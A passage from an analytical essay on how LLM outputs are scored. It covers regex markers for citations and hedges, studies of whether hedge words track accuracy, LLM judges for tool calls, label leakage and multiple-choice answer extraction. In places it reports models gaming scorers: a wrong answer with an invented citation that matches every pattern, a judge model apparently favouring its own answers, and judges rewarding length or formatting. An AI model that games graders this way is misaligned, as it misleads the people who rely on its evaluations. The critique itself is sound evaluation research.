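| Cite primary sources by name | Source citations | 0.03 | 0.82 |
| State what is unknown | Admissions of missing knowledge | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Put numbers on claims | Numerical confidence | 0 | Above 0 |

A model that follows instructions will therefore score higher whether or not its answers improve. For example, a model could write, "Sydney has been the capital of Australia since 1901 (Smith, 2015, n = 1,200). I am 95% confident. I don't have data on rural voters." This answer is wrong and cites a source that doesn't exist, but patterns for sources, sample sizes, confidence levels and admitted gaps in knowledge would probably all match it.

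The correct answer "Canberra" would match none of the regular expressions, so the low scores without GOLD are weak evidence that the models were unreliable. The models had not been asked for citations or percentages, and most people who ask for the capital of Australia don't want either.

The post also calls the new confidence figures calibrated, but calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and state 95% confidence every time. If one gets 95 right and the other gets 60, the first is calibrated and the second is overconfident by 35 points. A pattern that looks for percentages gives both the same score, because telling them apart requires an answer key.

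A second test in the post has a similar gap. The developer asked 12 models one medical question about GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Without GOLD, none of the ten models in the ranking gave a verifiable reference. With it, the answers included authors, years and sample sizes. That is an improvement only if the studies exist and support the claims, and the post doesn't report checking the new references. A program could look up each reference in a publication database, but a reader would have to judge whether the study supports the claim.

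The developer stresses that the scoring involves no AI and has zero variance. Any regex rules out self-preference and always gives the same text the same score, but that doesn't make the score valid. A model's score can also change from day to day if its answers change.

The post also emphasizes that a model running with GOLD proposed quality measures that matched those in the scoring program, although the developer had never mentioned the program to it. The model had just read instructions that list the same qualities, which is a simpler explanation than the developer's speculation that the model might have some awareness of its own reasoning.

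This circularity is easier to create than the kind that involves an LLM judge. It can arise when one person writes both the instructions and the patterns with the same idea of a good answer, even without a shared model or training data. It is also easier to see, because anyone with access to both texts can compare them. The scoring program is public, but ONTO keeps the full GOLD instructions on its own server, so a customer can measure the effect of the instructions but can't read them in full.

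The test shows that commercial models cite sources and admit gaps far more often when told to, and real citations would help readers check an answer. A comparison with a much shorter prompt would show how much of the gain comes from format. If "Add a source, a percentage and one thing you don't know" also raised the weakest model to about 5, the rest of GOLD would have added little that the program can detect. To find out whether the answers improved, the developer would have to measure something the instructions can't supply, such as the share of the 100 questions that each model got right with and without GOLD.

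## Whether hedge words track being right

A marker count measures how often a model expresses doubt, but not whether the answers it doubts are wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions, get 30 wrong and hedge on 30. Both have 30 hedged answers, even if A hedges only on its wrong answers and B only on correct ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a hedge | 25 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
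| Right answers with a hedge | 5 of 70 | 21 of 70 |
| Unhedged answers that are wrong | 5 of 70 (7%) | 21 of 70 (30%) |

A reader can mostly trust A's unhedged answers. B's hedges don't help the reader spot its errors, because B is wrong 30% of the time with or without them. Even a regular expression that found every hedge would give both models the same count. Telling the two models apart requires an answer key, as it does with the stated percentages in the GOLD test.

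### Marker confidence

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, combine the two kinds of information in a measure called marker confidence:

marker confidence = right answers containing the marker / all answers containing the marker

If A and B always hedged with "perhaps", the word's marker confidence would be 17% for A (5 of 30) and 70% for B (21 of 30). Marker confidence doesn't depend on what people understand by "perhaps". If a model were right 90% of the time when it wrote "perhaps", the word would still be a useful signal to anyone who knew that, as long as the model kept using it the same way.

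Liu and colleagues tested whether models do so by giving seven of them yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, maths, medicine and law. The prompt asked for an answer and exactly one marker. A program can check such answers, so the scoring avoids the penalty for hedging that EMBER found in LLM judges.

The researchers calculated each marker's confidence on one set of questions and used it to predict accuracy on another. The calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy, weighted by how often the model used each marker. Suppose a model writes "probably" in 60 of 100 answers and "certainly" in 40. The predicted accuracies are 70% and 90%, but the actual ones are 65% and 80%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 points.

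The results are in percentage points. For the last column, the model stated its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 instead of using a marker.

| Model | Markers, same dataset | Markers, different dataset | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 16.0 | 22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.6 | 24.8 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9 | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.7 | 20.4 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.8 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
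| GPT-4o mini | 7.7 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.6 | 11.8 | 7.6 |
| Average | 8.2 | 17.7 | 16.6 |

Markers predicted accuracy fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, but the error more than doubled on other datasets. Liu and colleagues write that markers always beat stated confidence numbers within a dataset, but GPT-4o is an exception in their results. The comparison also favours markers, because the researchers had matched them to the model's real accuracy but took the numbers at face value. If the answers that a model gives with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, an evaluator could correct its numbers in the same way.

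A marker can have a low calibration error and still be uninformative. If B's answers were 70% accurate on every set of questions, whichever marker it used, "perhaps" would have no calibration error, but it wouldn't help a reader tell which answers were more likely to be right. Liu and colleagues measured how much accuracy differed between markers using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Within a dataset it averaged 0.20, so if the markers' average accuracy was 70%, the standard deviation was about 14 percentage points.

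Some of that spread is luck. The study included markers that a model had used only ten times, and the accuracy of ten answers varies by about 14 points by chance if the true rate is 70%. Counting only markers that appeared at least 100 times lowered the coefficient to 0.12, and for GPT-4o from 0.14 to 0.07. The models' most common markers therefore differed little in accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 pairs of model and dataset included a marker with a confidence below 10%. This is weak evidence. The questions had two to five options, so guessing would be right 20% to 50% of the time, and even a model that hedged perfectly would rarely use a marker that meant "under 10%".

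### Why markers change meaning between datasets

Much of the change comes from how difficult the test is. A model that writes "fairly certain" after every answer might be right 90% of the time on an easy test and 50% on a hard one, so the phrase would seem to change meaning. In the study, the average correlation between a marker's confidence and the model's overall accuracy on the dataset was 0.76.

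The order of the markers also changed between datasets, which differences in difficulty alone would not cause. The rank correlation between datasets averaged only 0.21 and never exceeded 0.37. Rare markers don't explain this, because the correlation was also 0.21 when the researchers kept only markers with at least 100 uses. Even between an easy and a hard maths dataset, it was only 0.38 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.26 for Mistral.

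An evaluator who gives each hedge its own weight should therefore recalculate the weights for every model and benchmark. More accurate models used markers more consistently across datasets, but all seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Confidence estimated from repeated answers

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 mostly newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They asked whether a model's markers match its internal confidence, meaning how consistently it gives the same answer. For each question they sampled 20 more answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each one was consistent with the original sentence:

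internal confidence = 1 − (inconsistent answers + half the unclear ones) / 20

If 14 answers agree with the original, 4 contradict it and 2 are unclear, internal confidence is 1 − 5/20, or 0.75, because each unclear answer counts as half a contradiction. Internal confidence can be high even when the answer is wrong. A model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia has an internal confidence of 1.

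A hedge also may not match the model's internal confidence. Qwen3 32B wrote, "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia," although all its other answers agreed. On that dataset, its internal confidence averaged only 0.35 when it wrote "uncertain."

Liu and Cohan averaged internal confidence for each marker and tested how well the averages predicted confidence in new sentences. The predictions were typically off by 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

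| Dataset | "Probably" | "Possibly" |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| PopQA (facts about people and works) | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.96 | 0.86 |

"Probably" indicated more confidence than "possibly" on all 11 datasets, as an English speaker would expect. But "possibly" indicated much more confidence on SciQ than "probably" did on SimpleQA, so the words are comparable only within a dataset.

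Most of the consistency in how the models ranked their markers came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and with it included, the rank correlation was at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash, and it stayed high for only two models. A program that only sorts answers into hedged and unhedged may therefore lose little by ignoring which hedge the model used.

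### Rating how decisive a sentence sounds

Liu and Cohan also examined whether models sound as confident to readers as they are internally. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the decisiveness of each sentence from 0 (hesitant) to 1 (certain), and checked this judge against people in two ways.

The judge's scores correlated at 0.68 with averaged human ratings of 800 texts, which accounts for a little under half of the variation. This was the best of eight judges, and because it was chosen using the same texts, the figure is probably a slight overestimate.

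On sentences with 16 common hedges, the results looked much better. The judge's average score for each hedge was within 0.08 of the median probability that survey respondents gave it. For "likely", the average was 0.71 and the median was 0.70. However, the judge's prompt contained sample ratings for at least four of the 16 phrases, including 0.689 for a sentence with "probably", which had a survey median of 0.70. For those phrases, the check partly measures whether the judge copied its examples.

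The measurement thus relied on language models again at nearly every stage. Gemini models found the markers, compared the repeated answers, graded correctness and rated decisiveness, and three of the 13 models under study were also from the Gemini family. The risk of circularity depends on the task. Gemini agreed with human annotators on 98% of 300 consistency checks, and in a separate sample it missed no markers and was right about 97% of those it found. Such simple tasks leave little room for favouritism, but there is more in rating decisiveness, because the judge agreed with people much less closely.

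How well a model appears to judge decisiveness also depends on the type of text. GPT-5 had a rank correlation of only 0.53 with people on the 800 texts. But Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, report 0.92 for GPT-5 against their own labels on 100 answers. Those answers came from a model they had trained on nine levels of doubt, from "impossible" to "certain", so the wording was much more uniform. A short word list might have rated those answers nearly as well as GPT-5 did.

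Eikema and colleagues used GPT-5 to score how closely a model's decisiveness matched its internal confidence. A perfect match scores 1. A model that always sounded certain would score 0.9 on answers it gives 90% of the time and 0.1 on answers it gives 10% of the time. The measure weights all confidence levels equally, so that model would score about 0.5 overall.

With an ordinary prompt, three open models scored 0.52 or 0.53 on PopQA for how faithfully their wording reflected their internal confidence. They scored 0.55 to 0.59 when the prompt asked them to express uncertainty, and 0.71 to 0.79 after training on answers with suitable hedges. The training also slightly lowered their accuracy, so a higher score doesn't mean more accurate answers.

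### A small trained classifier

A small trained model is a middle option between a regular expression and an LLM judge. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained one to estimate how confident a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100. Their confidence mapper uses DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, to encode the sentence as numbers, and a final layer to turn those numbers into a score.

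To build a test set, the researchers had GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write answers at five levels of confidence. Five people rated each of 10,000 sentences. The researchers discarded ratings far from the average for the intended level and kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings. This table compares each method with the average human rating. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, and the cost and time cover scoring one model's answers on SimpleQA.

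| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error (points) | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 50.7 | 7.1 | Near zero | 1.3 seconds |
| Mapper trained on levels set by language models | 85.2 | 9.2 | Near zero | 1.3 seconds |
| GPT-5, simple prompt | 183.2 | 13.5 | $0.53 | 678 seconds |
| GPT-5, decisiveness prompt | 278.4 | 16.7 | $3.12 | 638 seconds |
| GPT-5 mini, decisiveness prompt | 385.4 | 19.6 | $0.67 | 551 seconds |

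The mapper is clearly faster and cheaper, but its advantage in accuracy is probably smaller on other texts. The best version was trained on leftover ratings from the same survey, so it was fitted to that survey's scale and GPT-5 was not. The filtering also removed about three quarters of the ratings, including many on which people disagreed with the intended level. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that readers could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70% confidence. An error of 7 points from the average is small compared with that 40-point gap, but few readers' interpretations may be close to the average.

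The study does not report the error of a regular expression. Because the mapper reads whole sentences, it could learn that "unlikely" expresses doubt or that "could" sometimes doesn't. We don't know whether it does this better than a carefully written list, which has the advantage that anyone can see why a sentence received its score.

Tao and colleagues then used the mapper to test whether hedges separate right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. In the opening example, it would be 0.88 for model A and 0.50 for model B, the same as guessing.

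| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 behaved like model B. Its numbers were much more informative than its words, so it had some information about its own accuracy that its wording did not convey. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges, by contrast, tracked its accuracy well when the prompt asked for them, but its numbers were useless. A benchmark that scores hedging should report the exact prompt, since the same model can hedge informatively under one prompt and almost at random under another.

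These figures count a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so they also reflect how well a model chooses which questions to decline. To reproduce the figures, a hedge counter would need a separate rule for refusals.

### Performed hesitancy

Researchers can test whether a hedge was warranted when a question has an answer key. An essay on ethics or technology policy usually has no answer key, and a writer can sound thoughtful by hedging without saying what is uncertain. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this performed hesitancy and tries to distinguish it from genuine markers of doubt.

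A genuine marker limits a claim or ties it to evidence, as in "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair" memory. Performed hesitancy sounds doubtful but does neither, as in "These are complex questions with no easy answers." Bakhshi compared 75 argumentative texts by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four language models. The table gives the number of markers per 100 sentences, and the last two columns are calculated from the first two.

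| Writers | Genuine | Performed | Total | Genuine per performed marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 28.3 | 5.7 | 34.0 | 5.0 |
| Non-experts | 18.2 | 5.8 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Language models | 24.2 | 11.4 | 35.6 | 2.1 |

Experts and language models used almost the same total number of markers, but performed hesitancy made up 17% of the experts' markers and 32% of the models'. A count that combined performed hesitancy with the other markers would not show this difference, or the one between models A and B.

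Bakhshi's own ratio gives another order, with language models ahead of non-experts. Its formula divides the genuine markers per sentence by the performed markers per sentence plus one:

ratio = genuine / (performed + 1)

Adding one to the denominator avoids division by zero when a text has no performed markers. But performed markers average only about 0.1 per sentence, so the added one dominates the denominator. The ratio is 0.242 / 1.114, or 0.22, for language models and 0.182 / 1.058, or 0.17, for non-experts. It is therefore close to the rate of genuine markers alone and barely reflects the excess of performed hesitancy it was meant to show.

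The finding that models perform hesitancy twice as often also needs checking. A language model labelled the markers, and Bakhshi did not formally test its labels against human coders' labels. The models were also told to engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human writers were not. Bakhshi thinks this instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have encouraged phrases such as "remains an open question". It may also explain why 24% of the models' essays ended without a resolution, compared with 3% of the experts'.

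Even a perfect labeller would judge only the wording. As with the citations in the GOLD test, it would count "Some studies suggest" whether or not the studies exist. Saying that an issue is complex may also be the honest conclusion of a careful argument, so an expert would still have to judge whether the doubt is warranted.

### Different languages

Liu and colleagues studied only English, as did Bakhshi. Liu and Cohan cite research on Japanese, Turkish, Vietnamese and Spanish as evidence that people hedge differently across languages and cultures. Language models' hedging also varies by language. GPT-4o's markers were mostly hedges in Japanese and mostly boosters in Mandarin.

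If a model hedges more often in one language than in another, its hedges can mean something different there, even if it is equally accurate in both. Suppose model A also gets 30 of 100 questions wrong in Japanese and again hedges on 25 of those errors, but politeness leads it to hedge on 35 right answers instead of 5. The marker confidence of its hedges rises from 17% to 58%. Its unhedged answers are still fairly reliable, with 5 of 40 wrong, but readers have twice as many hedged answers to check. An evaluator who applied the English figure to the Japanese answers would greatly underestimate how many of the hedged ones were right, so evaluators need a separate set of checked answers in each language to measure marker confidence.

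## Using programs to check language-model judges

On tasks where fixed rules can decide what counts as right, an evaluator can check a language-model judge by running a program that applies those rules to the same answers and seeing where the two differ. This avoids asking people to label thousands of answers. Counting hedges, by contrast, can't show whether a judge graded an answer correctly.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) did this for tool calling, in which a language model handles a request by choosing functions for a computer to run. Each of its 3,808 synthetic tasks has a request, 8 to 19 available tools and a reference sequence of two to five calls. Each request comes in easy, medium and hard versions, and the harder versions are vaguer. Five language models proposed calls and six LLM judges scored them, giving 321,648 judge-answer pairs. The judges scored every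 answer once with the reference sequence in the prompt and once without it.

### Four rules for scoring tool calls

The program compares a model's calls with the reference and gives four scores from 0 to 1:

- Tool selection = 1 − (extra tools + missing tools) / expected tools, with a minimum of 0
- Parameters = the average over the model's calls, where a call earns 1 if its parameter names match the reference, 0.5 if it only adds extra names, and 0 if it leaves any out or uses an unexpected tool
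- Sequence = positions with the expected tool / expected calls
- Query coverage = expected tools that the model called / expected tools

Suppose the reference is A, B, C and a model calls A, then C. Tool selection and coverage are both 0.67, because one of three tools is missing. Sequence is 0.33, because C is in the second position, where the reference has B.

The judges scored the same four qualities, but could only give 0, 0.5 or 1. For each score:

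alignment = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|

Verma and colleagues averaged this alignment over the four qualities and all the answers. A judge can't always reach 100%. When the sequence score is 0.33, for example, the closest score the judge can give is 0.5, which gives an alignment of 0.83.

### Judges with and without the reference

The table shows each judge's average alignment in per cent, calculated from the paper's results for the four open-weight models, which anyone can download. The last row shows an imaginary judge that gives every answer full marks, so its alignment equals the program's average score for the answers.

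| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 89.1 | 85.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.9 | 86.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| Full marks for everything | 84.2 | 84.2 |

The models made few mistakes, so a judge could reach nearly the same 86% alignment without reading the answers. Without the reference, the six judges beat such a judge by only about 1 to 2 points. With it, QwQ was about 5 points ahead and Gemini was 2 points behind.

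The prompt without a reference included an instruction to give full marks by default, and the judges mostly seem to have followed it. They agreed with one another more often without the reference (92.6% of the time) than with it (79.1%), even though they had less information about what was right.

On hard requests without a reference, most results fell between 77% and 82%, whatever the size of the judge. Verma and colleagues call this a ceiling and attribute it mainly to the difficulty of the task. A simpler explanation is that the judges give full marks by default. On Llama 3.3 70B's answers to hard requests, a judge that gave full marks for everything would score 84.5%, and the six judges scored between 83.3% and 84.6%.

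When the researchers changed the default to half marks, alignment on hard requests rose by 1 point or less for the three strongest models' answers. It rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest, whose answers contained more mistakes.

Surprisingly, seeing the reference lowered alignment for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Verma and colleagues think these judges relied on the reference too much, and tested this by giving judges a reference from an unrelated task. On easy requests, Gemini's alignment was 90.7% with the right reference, 92.5% with the unrelated one and 95.7% with none.

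These results don't fit the explanation well. A judge that compared the calls with an unrelated reference would have found almost no matching tools and rejected nearly everything, so its alignment would have dropped sharply. Having any reference in the prompt seems to have affected Gemini more than the reference's contents did.

A program can also help detect self-preference without human labels. GPT-5.4 was both a judge and one of the five models, and on average it scored its own answers 0.012 higher than the program did. This was within the range for the other models, which it scored from 0.024 lower to 0.034 higher than the program did. On sequence alone, however, it scored itself 0.172 higher than the program did, compared with at most 0.008 higher for any other model. GPT-5.4 may have favoured its own answers, or it may have put calls in an order that works but the program rejects.

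### When the rules reject a valid answer

The sequence rule penalizes some orders that work. In one task, a user asks whether a purchase of $184.73 was unusual. The reference checks the time of the purchase, then the amount, then combines the two results. Llama 3.3 70B checked the amount before the time. Neither check depends on the other's result, so both orders work. The program gave 0.33 because only the last call was in the expected position, while QwQ gave full marks.

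Verma and colleagues describe this as a real ambiguity in what sequence accuracy means. For the user, though, the swap makes no difference, and a better rule could allow for it:

sequence = required "before" relations that hold / all required "before" relations

Both checks must come before the combined result, and both did, so Llama would score 2/2. This rule would also be fairer to a model that skips a step. If the reference is A, B, C and the model calls B, then C, the original rule gives 0 because both calls are one position early.

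The rules can also accept a wrong answer, because they compare the names of parameters but not their values. A model that checked a purchase of $18,473 instead of $184.73 would still get full marks from the program.

To find out how often the rules were wrong, Verma and colleagues had one person review each of 120 answers to hard requests. The reviewers agreed with 92.7% of the program's 480 scores. They agreed least on parameters (82.5%), where disagreements usually arose because the program had marked down an extra parameter that the tool allows. Some disagreements on tool selection involved tools with nearly the same function, such as `validate_jurisdictional_limits` and `assess_jurisdictional_limits`.

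The reviewers saw the program's score before giving their opinion, so they may have accepted some scores that they wouldn't have given themselves. This could explain why they accepted 97.5% of the sequence scores, even though the rule penalises harmless swaps. Showing people GPT-4's verdict on MT-Bench has the same problem.

The penalty for extra parameters hardly affects the comparison of judges, because fewer than 1% of all calls had extra parameters and no other parameter error. Removing the penalty would change each judge's alignment by less than 0.1 points.

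Verma and colleagues also replaced the 35 scores that reviewers had rejected and compared the judges with the corrected set. QwQ fell from first place to third in the table (it is listed as fourth in the text), and GPT-OSS 120B rose to first. They therefore recommend GPT-OSS 120B to anyone who wants a judge that agrees with people.

The figures behind this advice can't be right as described. Changing 35 of 480 scores could lower a judge's alignment by at most 35/480, or 7.3 points, even if each change turned a perfect match into a complete mismatch, but the paper reports drops of 7.5 to 10.2 points for four of the six judges.

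### Checking a model's labels by counting brackets

When a task has no right answer, a program can still count features of the text and compare the counts with a language model's labels. In *The Formalism Trap*, Shehata and Li (2026) used such a count to support their claim that judges reward wrong answers that look rigorous.

The data are 22,500 reasoning traces by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on three benchmarks. The prompts included misleading information and the supposed views of a group of other models. A judge model from a different family rated, from 1 to 5, how well each trace supported its claims with evidence.

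Gemini 3 Flash invented two or three labels for each trace, such as PERFORMATIVE_RIGOR, and a language model helped group these into 531 categories. To check that the labels described something real, Shehata and Li used regular expressions to count the code blocks, names in brackets or braces, and list items in each trace. They then compared each trace's total with whether the trace had a label containing a word such as PERFORMATIVE, PROCEDURAL, STRUCTURAL or THEATER.

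Traces with such a label averaged 10.57 of these formatting marks, compared with 7.85 for the rest. The correlation was 0.1557 (p < 10⁻¹²⁰). Shehata and Li call the correlation moderate and say it proves that the labels are grounded in objective features of the text.

### A tiny p-value and a weak correlation

A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong by chance if the two things were unrelated. It depends on both the correlation r and the number of traces n:

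t = r × √(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

A larger t gives a smaller p-value, but the strength of the link depends only on r. The square of r is the share of the variance in one measurement that the other accounts for. Here it is 0.1557², or 2.4%.

| Traces | t | p-value | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | Below 0.000001 | 2.4% |
| 22,500 | 23.6 | About 10⁻¹²¹ | 2.4% |

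The same correlation would be unremarkable in 100 traces. In 22,500, it gives a p-value close to the one Shehata and Li report, so they probably used all the traces. With a sample that large, even a correlation of 0.014 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although it would explain less than 0.02% of the variance.

The p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but nobody could tell from the count which traces have the label. If half the traces had the label, the standard deviation of the count would be about 8.7 marks, more than three times the difference between the two averages. Many traces without the label would therefore have more marks than a typical trace with it.

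Trace length or the type of task could also explain the link. The program counted marks per trace instead of per 100 words, so a long trace would tend to have more, and Gemini may have been more likely to call a long trace procedural. One of the three benchmarks consists of programming tasks, where brackets and code blocks are normal. Comparing traces of similar length within each benchmark would show whether any link remains.

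### Labels that contain the answer

Shehata and Li next used the labels to predict when a judge would be "captured", meaning that it rated the evidence highly although the answer was wrong. They defined this with a measure called dissonance:

dissonance = (evidence score − 1) / 4 − accuracy

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a judge counts as captured if the dissonance is above 0.5. The dissonance for a right answer is never above 0. For a wrong answer, it is 1 if the evidence score is 5 and exactly 0.5 if the score is 3. This means a judge counts as captured when the answer is wrong and the evidence score is 4 or 5.

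A statistical model predicted capture from the labels with an AUROC of 0.88, so it ranked a captured trace above an uncaptured one about 88% of the time. Shehata and Li conclude that the style of a trace determines whether the judge fails.

Gemini's input for labelling was the whole record, including the judge's comments, the evidence score and the accuracy, so its labels could reflect that a wrong answer had received a 5. One of the strongest predictors was a label named EVALUATOR_CAPTURE. This is label leakage, in which the data used for a prediction already contain information about the outcome.

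A small leak is enough to produce a high AUROC. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are wrong and the judge is captured on 9 of them, which is close to the study's rate. Suppose also that the labels reveal nothing except whether the answer was wrong. All 9 captured traces would have the "wrong" label, and so would 21 of the 91 uncaptured ones. The captured trace would rank higher in 70 of 91 comparisons and tie in the other 21:

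AUROC = (70 + 21/2) / 91 = 0.88

The labels in this example contain no information about style, yet they give the same result as the study. The real labels probably describe style to some extent, but we can't tell from the reported figure how much of the prediction comes from style.

Testing on new traces doesn't solve the problem, because Gemini had seen the scores for those too. For the same reason, leakage could explain much of the average AUROC of 0.75 that Shehata and Li found when they trained on two benchmarks and tested on the third.

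The regex check does not help either. It shows that some labels are weakly related to formatting, which could be true whether or not Gemini used the judge's scores. It also covers the wrong labels. The six strongest predictors of capture, including SOCIAL_CONFORMITY and EVALUATOR_CAPTURE, contain none of the four example words the paper gives for the check.

A cleaner study would give Gemini only the reasoning trace. It could also use the formatting counts to predict capture, since a regex run only on the trace can't leak the judge's score. To test whether formatting causes the high ratings, the researchers could add lists and brackets to a wrong answer without changing its content, as EMBER does with hedges, and have the judge rate both versions.

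The paper also proposes using the prediction model as a filter to catch captured judges. At its strictest setting, the filter raised only one false alarm among 4,104 uncaptured traces, but it caught only about 10 of the 396 captured ones (3%). Anyone with the information Gemini used could find all 396 by checking the accuracy and the evidence score directly.

The meaning of "captured" is also somewhat unclear here. Shehata and Li describe accuracy as the judge's verdict in one place and as an objective check in another. If it was the judge's verdict, the judge marked the answer wrong and merely rated the reasoning as well supported.

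### When the program misreads the answer

A program can make more mistakes than a judge even on multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is a single letter, because it first has to find the model's chosen letter in the response. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem by auditing eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with ten models and 48,662 questions.

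Their rule-based extractor tries four rules in turn, and starts from the last line of the response each time:

1. Find "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D.
2. Find a line that contains only one of these letters.
3. Find a line that starts with one of them, unless a closing bracket comes next.
4. Find one of them standing alone anywhere in a line.

The extractor works well if the model writes "Answer: C". Under the rules as printed, it would misread the following three invented responses.

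| Response | Model's answer | Extracted answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is C." and, on the next line, "Option D ignores the deadline." | C | D |
| "This is a case for option C." | C | A |
| "Both keys match, so the answer is C." | C | B |

The last two errors are easy to fix. The extractor reads the word "a" as option A because it ignores case, and it takes the B from "Both" because it doesn't check that the letter stands alone. No simple pattern can fix the first error, because the program would have to detect that D appears only as a rejected option.

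Berriche and colleagues instead used GPT-5.4 to find the answer and mark it correct or incorrect. They instructed it to report what the model had written, without guessing or repairing anything. In one case, Llama 3.3 mentioned the correct answer, contradicted itself several times and never settled on a choice. GPT-5.4 recorded that there was no answer, and the response counted as wrong.

People agreed with GPT-5.4 on all 80 decisions in a random sample, but a sample that small could miss an error rate of 3%. The researchers therefore also chose 120 difficult cases: 60 in which GPT-5.4 had found no answer and 60 in which its verdict differed from the extractor's. Two people labelled each case independently and then resolved their differences. GPT-5.4 was right in 113 cases (94%).

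The two methods disagreed on 50,456 of 414,520 multiple-choice verdicts, or about 12%. Each verdict is either correct or incorrect, so one method is wrong whenever they disagree. If GPT-5.4 was right in about 94% of these disagreements, as in the difficult sample, the extractor was wrong on roughly 11% of all multiple-choice verdicts.

GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the ten models tested, so Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 regrade the answers of every model except Claude. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. The largest change was in GPT-5.4's score, which was 0.22 points higher when it graded its own answers than when Claude graded them. There was little room for favouritism because the judges only had to find a letter in each answer and compare it with a key.

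The choice of extraction rule can greatly change a model's score. On one benchmark, Primus-Merged, a small specialised model, scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the answer and 80.0% when only the start of the same response had to match. Both scores came from fixed rules, so they don't show how a program compares with a judge. The median difference for the eight affected models was only 1.3 points.

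Because the effect differs so much between models, it can change a ranking. A strict extractor favours models that write in the format it expects. On another benchmark, a rule took the first letter it found in an explanation as the answer, and Primus-Merged scored 48 points below comparable models. Some of that gap could reflect lower ability, because Primus-Merged was compared with other models, not with its own corrected score.

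Evaluators also have to decide what to do with answers that the program can't read. On one task, it could read only 2 of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers, and both were right. The benchmark excluded the other 998, which gave a score of 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Neither figure is a good measure of the model's ability. It scored 70.9% after Berriche and colleagues standardised the test and used GPT-5.4 as the judge.

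Standardising all eight benchmarks in this way raised the average score by 1.3 to 32.9 points, depending on the benchmark. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in at least one benchmark's ranking. These changes can't be attributed to the judge alone, because the researchers also changed some prompts and allowed some models to write longer answers.

GPT-5.4's prompt included the correct answer, which could bias the judge toward extracting that answer from an unclear response. An evaluator could avoid this by leaving the correct answer out of the prompt and having a program compare it with the letter the judge extracts.

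## Correcting a judge's verdicts for length and style

An evaluator can also use a program's count to correct the judge's score for a preference that has little to do with quality. The best-known example is AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with a baseline answer that GPT-4 Turbo also wrote, and gives the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

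*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) varied the models' prompts and showed that this judge strongly preferred long answers. The baseline model scores 50% by definition against its own ordinary answers. It scored 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9% when asked to be concise.

AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people also tended to prefer longer answers. The judge's preference for them became a problem once developers competed on the leaderboard, because making answers longer is much easier than making them better.

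### The length-controlled win rate

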